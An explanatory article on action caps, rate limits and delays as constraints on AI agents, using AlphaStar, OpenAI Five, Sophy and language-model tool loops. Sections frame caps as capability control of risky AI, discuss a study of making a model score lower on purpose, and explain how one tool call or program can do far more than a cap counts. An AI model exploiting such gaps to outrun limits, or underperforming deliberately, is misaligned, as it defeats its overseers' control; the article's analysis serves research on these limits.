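# Rate limits and action budgets as human-likeness constraints on language-model agents

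## What is an action cap meant to do to an AI agent?

An action cap limits how much an AI system may do, either in a given period or over a whole task. In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game, a program can give far more orders per minute than a person can, so DeepMind limited the actions per minute of AlphaStar, its program that reached the game's top league. Developers also cap language-model agents, which search the web, edit files and run programs on a user's behalf. These caps limit an agent's requests to outside tools, the text it processes or the rounds of work it goes through. A cap is simple to impose, but what it achieves depends on what it counts and what the person imposing it wants from it.

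### One research question, step by step

A language model is a program that continues a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop, in which it reads its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. *ReAct* (2022) structured this loop as alternating thought, action and observation, a form that many later agents follow.

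Suppose a user asks an agent when the architect of a certain town's railway station died. The agent has the same two tools that *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its web research agents. The search tool takes a query and returns a list of titles, snippets and addresses. The browse tool takes an address and returns the full text of the page. The run might go as follows, with invented but plausible token counts.

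1. The model writes a short note on what it needs to find out and a request to search for the station's architect, about 100 tokens in all. The request is a tool call. The model cannot reach the web itself, so the surrounding program runs the search and adds the results, some 1,000 tokens, to the text that the model reads next.
2. Two of the results look promising. The model asks for both pages, which makes two tool calls, and 6,000 tokens of text come back. One page names the architect.
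3. The model searches for the architect's name together with the word "obituary". Another 1,000 tokens of results come back, and one snippet contains a date.
4. The model writes its answer and calls no tool, which ends the loop.

Each pass through the loop is a step, and a step may contain no tool call, one or several. This run took four steps and four tool calls. The model wrote about 400 tokens and read about 8,000 tokens of results. The number of steps and the number of tool calls can differ. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to building agents on the company's Claude models, gives the example of a coding job that takes four steps and five tool calls. Readers can't tell the number of tokens from the visible answer, because many models reason at length in text that the user never sees, and OpenAI counts that text as output.

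### Stopping an agent and slowing it down

An action budget limits the total number of calls, tokens or steps an agent can use on a task, however long the task takes. Liu and colleagues define a separate allowance *b<sub>i</sub>* for each tool *i* and require *c<sub>i</sub>(x)* ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* for every question *x*, where *c<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the number of calls the agent makes to that tool on that question. In their experiments, a run ended when the agent gave an answer or used up any one tool's allowance.

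On the railway question, a budget of three tool calls or two steps would stop the agent after it learned the architect's name but before it could look for the date. A budget of 5,000 tokens would run out partway through the two pages. Anthropic gives software developers a setting that caps the number of steps, which is unlimited by default. A cap of two would stop the coding job after the agent had found three failing tests and read the relevant files, but before it had changed any code.

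A budget has an effect only if the agent would otherwise exceed it. When Liu and colleagues allowed 100 calls to each tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches and opened one or two pages per question on average, so the budget made no practical difference for most questions.

A rate limit is a maximum number of units per period of time. If the railway agent is limited to one tool call a minute, it still makes the same four calls, reads the same pages and gives the same answer, but about three minutes later. Commercial rate limits work this way. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists maximum requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A program that exceeds a limit receives an error and, usually, the number of seconds to wait before trying again. The length of the period also matters, because the company may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, and a short burst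 can then break the limit even if the total for the minute is within it.

Anthropic applies these limits to a whole customer organisation, which may be running many agents, and says they are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity. They have nothing to do with human-likeness. At the lowest standard tier, an organisation using Claude Fable 5.2 can send 4,000 requests and receive 100,000 output tokens (roughly 75,000 words) per minute.

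A deadline turns a rate limit into a budget, because an agent limited to *r* calls a minute can make only about *rT* calls in *T* minutes. A rival has a similar effect. In StarCraft, the opponent keeps moving while a slowed program waits, so the program falls behind. The railway question has neither a deadline nor a rival, so the rate limit only makes the user wait longer.

Some budgets are only advice. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole run, which covers the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its final text. In the worked example, an agent with 100,000 tokens audits code for security problems. It uses 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens on its first three requests, which leaves 81,000. The model receives a running countdown and paces itself by it, but it can overrun. A developer who wants a hard stop that works whatever the model does has to set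 a separate limit on each request.

### Limiting what a system can do

That difference matters because the case for caps rests on enforcement. A designer has trained a system to achieve some result, such as winning games or answering questions correctly, and wants it to stay within human limits while doing so. One way is to change what the training rewards. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) did this for agents in three-dimensional games by penalising behaviour that people seldom show, such as shaking and spinning. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes similar penalties and the work of adjusting their size so that the agent still plays well.

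The other way is a mechanical constraint, a limit enforced from outside that leaves the system's aims and skill unchanged. The AlphaStar team, for instance, put a monitoring layer between the program and the game to limit the rate of actions. Writers on AI risk make a similar distinction. EA Forum's *Capability control method* contrasts methods that restrict what an AI can do with "motivation selection", which restricts what it wants to do. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An action cap is one of the methods that restrict what an AI can do.

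An action cap needs only a counter, and anyone can check that it works. The designer does not have to define human behaviour or find the right size for a penalty. But because the cap only limits the number of actions, it leaves the system's aim unchanged, and any pressure to get a better result becomes pressure to get more out of each permitted action.

### Three goals for a cap

A cap can serve at least three goals, and people who propose one do not always say which they have in mind.

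One purpose of an action cap is to make a contest fair. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, call a competition unfair when circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Strength, for example, should affect weightlifting but not chess. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, justified AlphaStar's limits in these terms, arguing that the game's designers had human speed in mind and that removing that restriction "changes the nature of the game". *AIRTBench* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It tests how well they can attack other AI systems, and includes rate limits partly to make the comparison with human operators "more equitable".

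Another goal is human-like behaviour, which in games usually means play that an observer cannot tell from a person's. Speed is a small part of this, since an observer can recognise a bot by its pixel-perfect aim even if it rarely fires. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) lists reaction time and action rate alongside imperfect sight and hearing, forgetting, divided attention, emotion and the habit of doing things for fun that do not help to win.

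Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tested how closely agents play like people when only physical limits are imposed. Their agents learned to land a simulated spacecraft with delays in perceiving, moving and recovering after each action, a minimum press of 80 milliseconds, and a reduced ability to sense small changes in speed and tilt. The reward was the same as for agents without these limits. Twenty people new to the game pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained agents 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. Across 22 measures of play combined, the constrained agents were 4.12 units from the human players and the unconstrained agents 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 units apart.

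The limits made the agents more like people overall, but they left a wide gap and made the match worse on five measures. For example, people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the unconstrained agents took 146 and the constrained agents took 131 despite their delays. The human sample was a small informal pilot, so the ranking of the two groups of agents is more trustworthy than their exact distances from human behavior.

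The third goal is to keep what the system can achieve below some level, regardless of fairness or resemblance to humans. The EA Forum entry lists "stunting", or deliberately holding back a system's abilities, among the ways of controlling a dangerous AI, and an action cap could be one way to do this.

A cap that achieves one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the others, and two of them conflict. A fair contest must leave the agent free to win, because its purpose is to find out who is better, while a ceiling must prevent the agent from winning. Human-likeness requires no particular level of skill, since even champions are human. A cap can also easily impose a ceiling without making the agent human-like. An agent with a budget of zero calls will never find the railway architect, but it does not behave like a poor researcher either.

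In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues gave a language model a small trained add-on whose strength they could raise to lower its test scores. On multiple-choice questions, they could hit a chosen score to within 1.9 percentage points. But at the lowest scores, up to 97% of the new mistakes fell on a single answer letter, while no naturally weaker model in their comparison put even 30% of its answers on one letter. The failures looked more natural when the task was to write tool calls. The add-on changes the model itself rather than capping its actions, and they compared the result with weaker models rather than people. Still, the experiment shows that someone can control how well a system scores and have little control over how it fails.

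### Seven dimensions of fairness

Researchers have worked out fairness in more detail than the other two goals. Canaan and colleagues divide it into seven dimensions, and a game-playing program may differ from a person a little or a lot on each.

| Dimension | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 received the health and attack value of every unit in sight; a person has to click on each unit to see them |
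| Output | The available actions, and the speed, strength and precision of acting | The same agents named an ability, a target and an offset in one action; a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, far more often than a person could play |
| Knowledge | Facts about the game that others have compiled | The chess computer Deep Blue consulted a database of openings and endgames during play |
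| Compute | Computational power | Deep Blue searched through future positions, much as if a person had spare boards on which to try out moves |
| Psychological | Variation caused by fear, joy or fatigue | Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, pointed to fear and the need for rest |
| Common-sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid |

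An action cap affects only part of the second row. It limits how many actions a system takes, or how fast it takes them, but not how precise they are, how much each one accomplishes or how soon the system reacts. Even a limit on reaction speed can leave a gap between agents and human players. The Dota 2 agents had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, yet one AI researcher watched them interrupt spells and combine their powers in ways that seemed impossible for human players.

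Still, there is a case for concentrating on output. Canaan and colleagues observe that contests between people do the same, since organisers create weight classes and ban certain drugs but treat a better memory or deeper calculation as part of a player's skill. A cap on a machine's actions follows that custom. However, the custom works because people differ only so much in memory, practice and powers of calculation. Machines may fall outside that range, and Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require a system that was almost human.

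An AI can far outperform a person even when both are allowed the same number of actions. In Go, players take turns placing one stone at a time, so the rules already give both sides the same allowance. DeepMind's AlphaGo still beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, with a human assistant placing its stones, because of what it had learned beforehand and what it computed between moves. In StarCraft, by contrast, acting quickly is a large part of the game, so a limit on actions removes an important advantage. The effect of a cap on a language-model agent therefore depends on how much of its advantage over a person comes from the number and speed of its actions, and how much from the learning and computation behind each one.

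## What did action caps do to game-playing agents?

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's actions for these matches, but when it released the recordings the following month, many viewers complained that the program had still won by speed.

In StarCraft, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players measure their speed in actions per minute (APM). Speed matters most in battle, because a player who directs each unit separately can beat a larger army. Simple programs had exploited this for years by controlling dozens of units individually in ways no person could. They still lost to strong human players because they were poor at the rest of the game.

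### The limits of December 2018

DeepMind imposed four limits at once, each over a different period.

| Period | Highest average rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

The software ignored any action beyond these limits. AlphaStar could not keep up its top speed for long, but it could save actions for a burst. If it did nothing between bursts, it could fit six five-second bursts of 50 actions into a minute, spending half the minute at 600 APM. The limits did not restrict timing within a burst, so in principle AlphaStar could have given all 50 orders in one second, a momentary rate of 3,000 APM, and then waited four seconds.

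DeepMind took these values from statistics on human players, which include many actions that achieve nothing. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, describes playing two games against the built-in computer opponent, one with deliberate extra clicks and one without. The first averaged 130 APM and the second 50, but they went about equally well. A person can also hold down a key to repeat an order, which on a modified computer can produce more than 100 repeats a second, or 6,000 APM.

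### What the recordings showed

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, studied the recordings to see when each side was fast. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and peaked at 495 over its busiest five seconds. MaNa averaged 270 and peaked at 615, so the human was faster on both measures.

But MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching back and forth between a group of workers and the main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base while keeping the units bunched together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable defenders, and used a special ability to lift others off the ground and disable them. It also spent a few actions to keep up production at home.

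Korzekwa collected 15 tournament recordings featuring players with a reputation for speed and sorted their busiest five-second periods by hand into combat and everything else. Professionals frequently reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but mostly peaked between 200 and 350 during it. Some combat peaks were higher, but these mixed fighting with rapid repeated orders to produce new units. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding 400 to 450 APM on fighting alone.

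In its five games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute (APM) in combat for five seconds on 14 occasions, and stayed above 500 for more than five seconds on six, all without a stray click. Its lowest peak in a game it won was just under 500 APM, whereas one professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of 215.

Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which periods counted as combat, and the software that measured APM could misplace events by a few seconds. The exact human ceiling is therefore uncertain. But the gap is wide enough to support Korzekwa's conclusion that speed substantially influenced the matches. It also suggests that the cap failed because DeepMind's five-second limit matched the rate at which people press keys when little is at stake, and AlphaStar could use the same allowance for precise orders in the middle of a fight.

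AlphaStar had another advantage that saved it actions. A person sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the game's camera to see the rest, while the version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa in December 2018 could see everything visible to its units at the same time. In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move a camera. That version had only half as much training as the December one, so the result does not show how much the camera mattered.

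### The version of October 2019

DeepMind then tightened the limits with the help of professional players. Vinyals and colleagues allowed the new version at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates, down from an earlier limit of 50.

How strict the action limit is depends on what counts as one action. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the results, one action combines a choice of units, an order and a target, which the game's own counter may score as three actions. The limit works out at 264 actions a minute, or as many as 792 on the game's counter. Camera moves also counted towards the limit, although the game's counter leaves them out.

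The new version also played through a camera view, and its responses took effect about 110 milliseconds after an event appeared in its input. AlphaStar also set in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, so it could be slow to respond to unexpected events.

These changes removed the bursts. In games on Battle.net, the official online service, AlphaStar playing the Protoss faction averaged 187 effective actions a minute, a count meant to leave out redundant commands, compared with 165 for human players. In the busiest 0.1% of play, AlphaStar's rate was 503, compared with 739 for humans. Korzekwa reviewed recordings from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, all outside combat.

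The restricted AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's factions, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. Its best rating was 6,275, with Protoss. TLO, who had lost five games to the earlier version while playing an unfamiliar faction, was rated about 6,336. The restricted program was therefore close to a professional's level, but no longer clearly above it. The ratings don't isolate the cap's effect, because DeepMind changed the camera, the training and the range of factions at the same time.

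### More actions, worse play

Vinyals and colleagues tested the cap separately in a smaller experiment. They trained agents under seven limits, from no actions at all to no limit, on one map with both sides playing Protoss. Training was shorter than for the full AlphaStar, at 10 billion steps, and left out the specialised opponents that the full version practised against. Each agent played half its training games against itself and half against past versions, facing the harder ones more often.

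The team rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. The ratings use Elo, a scale from chess on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A program that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per 5 seconds | Actions per minute | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | – | 1,392 |
| 200% | 44 | 528 | 1,411 |
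| 100% | 22 | 264 | 1,540 |
| 50% | 11 | 132 | 1,536 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 66 | 1,419 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 26 | 1,145 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the team's Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*/400</sup>). The agent with AlphaStar's own limit would therefore win about 59% of its games against the agent with no limit, 73% against the agent with a tenth of the allowance, and 50% against the agent with half the allowance.

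The lower half of the table shows that the number of actions allowed had little effect on the agent's rating over a wide range. Halving the limit lowered its rating by only 4 points. Even at 26 actions a minute, about one every two seconds, the agent was rated 542 points above the game's built-in elite computer opponent. An agent limited to few actions can still make good decisions about what to build, where to send its army and when to attack.

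The researchers were surprised that looser limits made the agent perform worse. Doubling the allowance lowered its score by 129 points, and removing the limit lowered it by 148. They suggest that an agent with more actions spends its training refining "micro-tactics", the fine control of units in battle, and learns a narrower range of strategies. Acting quickly wins games early in training, so the agent keeps getting better at that. A cap makes speed less rewarding and pushes the agent towards strategy.

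The team offered this only as a possibility and did not test it directly. Two features of the experiment also limit what we can conclude from it about people. First, all the agents received the same modest amount of training, and an agent with no limit might learn the neglected strategies with more training. Second, the opponents were other versions of AlphaStar. Human players cannot counter 500 precise orders a minute, so an uncapped agent might do better against them than its rating here implies.

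Among the action caps the team tested, one near human speed produced the strongest player, and only a severe cap produced a clearly weaker one. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to limit an agent's ability by capping its actions.

### The influence of human games

AlphaStar's play was humanlike partly because of the cap and partly because the agent was trained to imitate people. Before it played any games, it learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This training alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. The 22-action cap did not affect the agent's strength at this stage, as one would expect of a program that copies people and so has little need for more actions than they take.

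DeepMind then improved the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself towards whatever leads to wins. Throughout this stage, the training software penalised the agent for departing from human play. At every step, the penalty grew with the difference between the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions and those the imitation agent would have given. In some games the agent also received a reward for following a sequence of buildings and units from a human game.

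In a second set of tests under the same simplified conditions, the team added these ingredients one at a time.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

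The penalty alone added 380 points, more than twice what the agent gained from having a cap. The agent trained without human games did worse than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft, which scored 418. StarCraft allows far too many sequences of orders for an agent to find a good strategy by chance, and the penalty kept the agent trying things that people had already found to work.

Training on human games also held back abilities that the cap did not cover. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do only clumsily with groups they have set up beforehand. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent made little use of this ability, which they attribute to that training. TLO, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, judged that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve. He was judging an agent shaped by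 the cap, camera, delay and human training together. An agent with the same 22 actions and no training on human games might have used them quite differently, which is one reason to consider imitation as an alternative to caps.

Even under all these restrictions, AlphaStar did not play like a person. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised DeepMind, said it was as fast as the best players but called its style "unimaginably unusual". Korzekwa noted that the accounts suspected of being AlphaStar never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that strong players rely on. They also walled themselves into their own bases with badly placed buildings and stuck to plans that were clearly failing. One experienced opponent noticed odd behaviour near the end of a game, but became convinced it was AlphaStar only after watching the recording.

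### Speed limits in other games

OpenAI limited the speed of its Dota 2 agents, known together as OpenAI Five, partly to save computing power. Each of the five players on a Dota 2 team controls one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the game runs at 30 frames a second and that the program chose an action for each hero on every fourth frame. That allows each hero 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute.

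The same design produced a reaction delay. The program received four frames at once, and the game ran for another four while the program computed its response. An event therefore affected its actions five to eight frames later (167 to 267 milliseconds), depending on where in the group of four it fell. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in laboratory tests, and Berner and colleagues think they are probably slower during a real game.

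In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though this figure counts the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned as wins. A reaction delay in the human range did not limit it to human results. The delay also did not reduce the program's advantage in perception. Berner and colleagues did not think this advantage biased the comparison much, but they did not measure its effect.

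DeepMind did measure such advantages in a different game, Capture the Flag, played in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and a player can "tag" an opponent to send them back to their starting point. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trained agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people. After an opponent came into view, the agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, compared with 559 for people.

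The researchers then made the agents miss more often, without retraining them, and set them against a team of the game's built-in bots. The agents won less often as their accuracy fell. At human accuracy they were still more likely to win than humans were, though their average margin in flags was about the same. Slowing their tags had even less effect. Agents that took up to 375 milliseconds to tag an opponent won as often as before, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of their games.

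These tests used bots as opponents. A follow-up in Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used human opponents in *Capture the Flag*, with agents trained from the start to play with a 267-millisecond delay in what they saw. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, so tagging no longer explained their success, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags.

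The comparison also favoured people in some ways. Human players saw the game in much finer detail, and 17% of their successful tags were at long range, against 0.5% of the agents'. The agents were still better at moving around the map, working with a partner and judging when to go for the flag, so their lead did not come only from better hardware.

### Frequency and delay in a racing game

In a racing game, capping how often an agent acts has a different effect from delaying its reactions. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presented Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that Sony trained to drive in a realistic car-racing game. Sophy could change its steering and pedals ten times a second, while the game accepts up to 60 changes a second from a person. But Sophy responded to events in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with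 an estimated 200 to 250 milliseconds for the fastest professional athletes.

Scientists who reviewed the paper before publication doubted that limiting Sophy to ten changes a second was strict. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that "frequency in decisions is not the same as latency" and asked for a test with a delay of 250 milliseconds. Another, J. Christian Gerdes, who works on full-size automated racing cars, considered ten changes a second to be already at the high end of human ability. Cars respond too slowly for faster steering to help, so the cap hardly limited Sophy. In Gerdes's view, Sophy's edge came from acting at once on perfect information, and a program with those advantages should be expected to beat a human lap time.

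The team replied that people's smoother control made up for their slower reactions, and added the tests that the referee had asked for. They trained versions of Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three still achieved superhuman lap times. But these versions drove alone against the clock, and the version that raced champions had no added delay. The tests show that fast reactions were unnecessary for a fast lap, but they did not measure how much fast reactions help in traffic, where another driver may brake or swerve.

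The races suggest that learning was the larger factor. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts two team contests against four of the world's best players. In July 2021, the humans won by 86 points to 70. In October, with the same tracks, cars and opponents, Sophy won by 104 to 52. Sophy was limited to ten changes a second both times. Between the contests, Sony AI improved Sophy's practice situations and gave it a larger neural network.

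The original Sophy received the exact shape of the track and the position and speed of every other car, but this information also turned out to be unnecessary. Sony later trained a version that had only the view from its own car and onboard motion sensors. It consistently finished first against 19 opponents, even from the back of the starting grid. On one track it beat the original Sophy, because a camera image shows which way another car is pointing and the original's data did not.

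### Is delay a better constraint than an action cap?

Delay did the most damage in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game in which programs with no delay had already beaten professionals. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) put each action their agents chose in a queue, so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later. With longer queues, the agents learned more slowly and ended up playing much worse. The same thing happened in five of six older Atari games, and results in the sixth were mixed.

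A delayed agent has trouble because it does not know what the situation will be when its action takes effect. In Melee, a character may by then be jumping, rolling or stunned, and the right move differs in each case. The agent could in principle work this out from the actions waiting in the queue. But if there are |*A*| possible actions and *d* of them are waiting, the number of situations it must tell apart grows by a factor of |*A*|<sup>*d*</sup>.

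The researchers' remedy was to have the agent predict the present. They trained a second neural network, *P*, to estimate the next state of the game from the current state and an action. The agent starts from the last state it has seen, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and applies each waiting action in turn:

*s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *P*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>)

After *d* rounds, the agent has estimated the state in which its next action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state. People appear to do something similar when they return a tennis serve, because the ball moves too fast for them to react to it.

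Firoiu and colleagues tested the agents against Professor Pro, a player ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world. With a delay of 200 milliseconds and no prediction, the agent lost all six games after a week of training. With prediction, it won three and lost five after only three days of training. At 233 milliseconds, the predicting agent won two and lost five. These are few games, but they show an agent falling below a top human player because of a delay that all humans have.

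The delay did this without any meaningful cap on actions. The Melee agents acted 30 times a second, or 1,800 times a minute, more than four times the 400 APM that Firoiu and colleagues give as a rough maximum for top StarCraft players. In the debate over AlphaStar, one commentator proposed replacing the other limits with a single delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. Very fast and precise orders would lose much of their value because the units would have moved by the time the orders arrived. The agent would have to plan further ahead, and the designer would set one number instead of separate values for speed, accuracy and camera.

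The proposal is simple, but it no longer sets a human limit, since half a second is about twice a person's reaction time. AlphaStar's record also counts against it. The December 2018 version already took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, and it still won battles with bursts of orders that no professional could match. Some of its responses may have been much faster than that average, and a fixed delay would have prevented those, but many of the orders in a burst do not depend on reacting quickly. Once AlphaStar had decided to attack, it could direct dozens of units at once using information that was a third of a second old.

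An agent can also learn to make up for a delay. The Melee agents did so in part, the Capture the Flag agents well enough to beat strong players, and Sophy almost completely when driving alone. The simulated spacecraft pilots described earlier corrected a tilt sooner than people did, despite their delays. A delay seems to hurt performance less when the next quarter of a second is easier to predict. A car's speed and steering predict almost exactly where it will be on an empty track, while an opponent in a fighting game may do any of several things.

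At a delay of 300 milliseconds, Firoiu and colleagues' agent could not compute its predictions fast enough to keep up with the game. A faster computer or a more efficient network would have removed that obstacle, so the same delay may have little effect on later agents.

A delay and an action cap are therefore not interchangeable. An agent limited to 22 actions per five seconds but with no delay could dodge every attack it saw coming, while one with a human delay and no cap could give separate orders to every unit in its army. DeepMind used both for the final AlphaStar, and added the camera because neither limits how much an agent can watch at once.

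### What the limits left in place

The successful caps prevented superhuman bursts of actions. After October 2019, AlphaStar could no longer win a battle by giving 50 orders in five seconds, and the professionals who worked with DeepMind accepted its speed as fair.

The action cap did not make AlphaStar less precise. People under pressure click on the wrong unit or miss the spot, but AlphaStar's actions landed where it aimed them, to within one square of a 256-by-256 grid laid over the map. Some StarCraft players suggested adding random error to its clicks, with more error at higher speeds, as happens with people, but DeepMind did not do this. The Capture the Flag tests suggest that this change would have weakened AlphaStar without bringing its results down to human level.

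Action caps also left the agents' judgement strong but uneven, and made little difference to whether the agents had habits that people could exploit. Two professional game testers practised for six hours against a pair of Capture the Flag agents on one complicated map. They drew plans of the map, studied the routes the agents used most and learned to win consistently by avoiding them. When the map changed from game to game, the testers won only a quarter of the time. MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019 also came from finding a mistake that AlphaStar kept repeating.

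The largest remaining difference between AlphaStar and human players was experience. The cap limited how much AlphaStar could do in five seconds of a match, but not how many matches it played in training. DeepMind trained the final version for 44 days, running 16,000 games at a time for each agent in training. The most practised agent in the earlier version had played about 10 million games, the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft, which would take a person playing eight hours a day 600 years.

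## How much can one tool call, step or token do?

AlphaStar's action cap had a clear meaning because StarCraft fixes what one action can do. A player can order one unit or a whole army, but every selected unit receives the same order and moves and shoots only as fast as the game allows. No order can contain a rule such as "retreat whenever your health falls below a third". A player who wants 50 units to do 50 different things needs about 50 orders, so a cap on orders also limits how closely the player can control the army.

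A language-model agent's tool calls can differ greatly in how much they do. One call may click a button, while another may run a program that opens thousands of files and changes some of them, but a counter records each as one call.

### The amount of choice in an action

One action can convey much more information than another, depending on how many options the agent chooses from. An agent that takes *n* actions and picks each one from *k* options can produce *k*<sup>*n*</sup> different sequences. Picking one of them conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(*k*<sup>*n*</sup>) = *n* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) bits, where one bit is a choice between two options.

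*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible StarCraft actions at about 10<sup>26</sup> per step, compared with 18 in Atari games. The StarCraft number is large because each action combines an order, a set of units and a target. The table compares these actions with a mouse click and with a 2,000-token program written by a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary.

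| Action | Options | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Atari move | 18 | 4 |
| Click on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 2.1 million | 21 |
| AlphaStar action | 10<sup>26</sup> | 86 |
| Program of 2,000 tokens | 100,000<sup>2,000</sup> | 33,000 |

By this measure, one program can involve as much choice as 385 AlphaStar actions. AlphaStar would need almost a minute and a half to take that many actions under its cap.

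These figures are upper bounds. Most sequences of 2,000 tokens are gibberish, and in working code the start of a line often determines the rest. AlphaStar's figure is also inflated. An army of 50 units allows 2<sup>50</sup> different selections, which alone would account for 50 of the 86 bits, and many of those selections differ only in which of several identical soldiers they include.

The figures also measure how much choice an action allows, not how large its effect is. A confirmation box offers two options, or one bit, but the wrong click may delete a company's records, while a 2,000-token program may only print a poem.

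Empowerment comes closer to measuring effect. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) defines it as the most information that a sequence of *n* actions can carry into what the agent later senses. What the agent senses cannot hold more information about the actions than the actions contain, so *n* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) is also a ceiling on empowerment, but the true value can be far lower. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of it for agents in text-based games and on websites. In one game, immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares. It had the same choice of moves as an agent in the open, but its empowerment was very low because most of those moves changed nothing.

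Even empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about but not how much they matter, so the choice between keeping and deleting a company's records still counts as one bit. Empowerment is also hard to use as a cap, because Song and colleagues needed 800 recorded runs to estimate it in simple games.

### Programs as actions

Early language-model agents mostly called one tool at a time, using a fixed format such as JSON. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models write Python programs instead. In a single action, a program can repeat a call for every item in a list, pass one tool's output to another and use a rule to choose what to do next.

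The comparison between code and JSON tool calls used 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, with a limit of ten steps per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with code and 52% with JSON, averaging 5.5 and 7.6 steps respectively across all tasks. Unsolved tasks always used all ten steps, so part of the difference in steps reflects the higher success rate with code. On solved tasks alone, the averages work out at about 4 steps with code and 5.4 with JSON. The same model did better with JSON when a task needed only one call, which suggests that code helped on the longer tasks because it could combine calls.

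Anthropic and OpenAI now offer this to developers as programmatic tool calling. As Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains, the developer marks which tools a program may use. Claude then writes a Python program that calls them, and the program runs in an isolated container. The program pauses at each tool call until the developer's system returns the result. Claude sees only the program's final output. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same process with JavaScript.

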